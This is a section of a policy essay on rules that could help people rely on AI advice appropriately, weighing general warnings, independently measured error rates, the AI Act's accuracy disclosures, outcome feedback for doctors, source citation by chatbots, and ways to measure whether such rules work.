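### Rules that would supply usable evidence

General warnings are the weakest kind of evidence. All participants in the first of those experiments read that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Among those who then received no feedback, 89% still adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been wrong. They might have done even worse without the warning, but the experiment can't show this because everyone saw it. Still, a warning that applies equally to every answer cannot help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. A rule requiring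 companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI has the same weakness, although it has other uses.

Published error rates would be more useful, especially if someone other than the seller measured them and broke them down by type of case. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 95% of common cases and 50% of rare ones, and two thirds of cases are common. It is right 80% of the time overall. A doctor who knows only that figure can decide how much to rely on the system in general, but one who knows the separate rates can follow it in common cases and order another test in rare ones.

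The AI Act will partly address this. From December 2027 at the earliest, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to state in the instructions how accurate a system is, by what measure, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. In most of the areas the Act lists, however, suppliers will assess their own compliance. The information will go to the hospital or employer that uses the system, which is sensible if its staff read it and have time to act on it.

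The experiments suggest that requiring feedback would improve reliance more than requiring another disclosure. A rule could require hospitals to compare the AI's past advice with confirmed diagnoses and show doctors the results, including the cases in which they wrongly overrode it. Without those cases, feedback would mostly teach doctors to distrust the system. Reports of serious incidents are a poor substitute because they leave out the times when the system was right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Feedback works only where the correct answer eventually becomes known. It would help little with hiring, since an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

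A rule could require chatbots to name and link to any research or official document they refer to in an answer. This would fill the gap that Biswas and Lin found, but companies might add irrelevant links if regulators only counted them. Regulators would have to check whether a sample of the sources supported the claims.

To find out whether any of these rules worked, a government could give a random sample of people tasks with known answers, offer advice that is sometimes wrong, and calculate the two measures of reliance before and after the rule takes effect. A poll asking people how well they understand AI would be cheaper, but *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a test, and the average correlation was 0.055. All three studies came from one research programme, so the true figure is uncertain,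 but self-ratings are evidently no replacement for observing how people respond to wrong advice.
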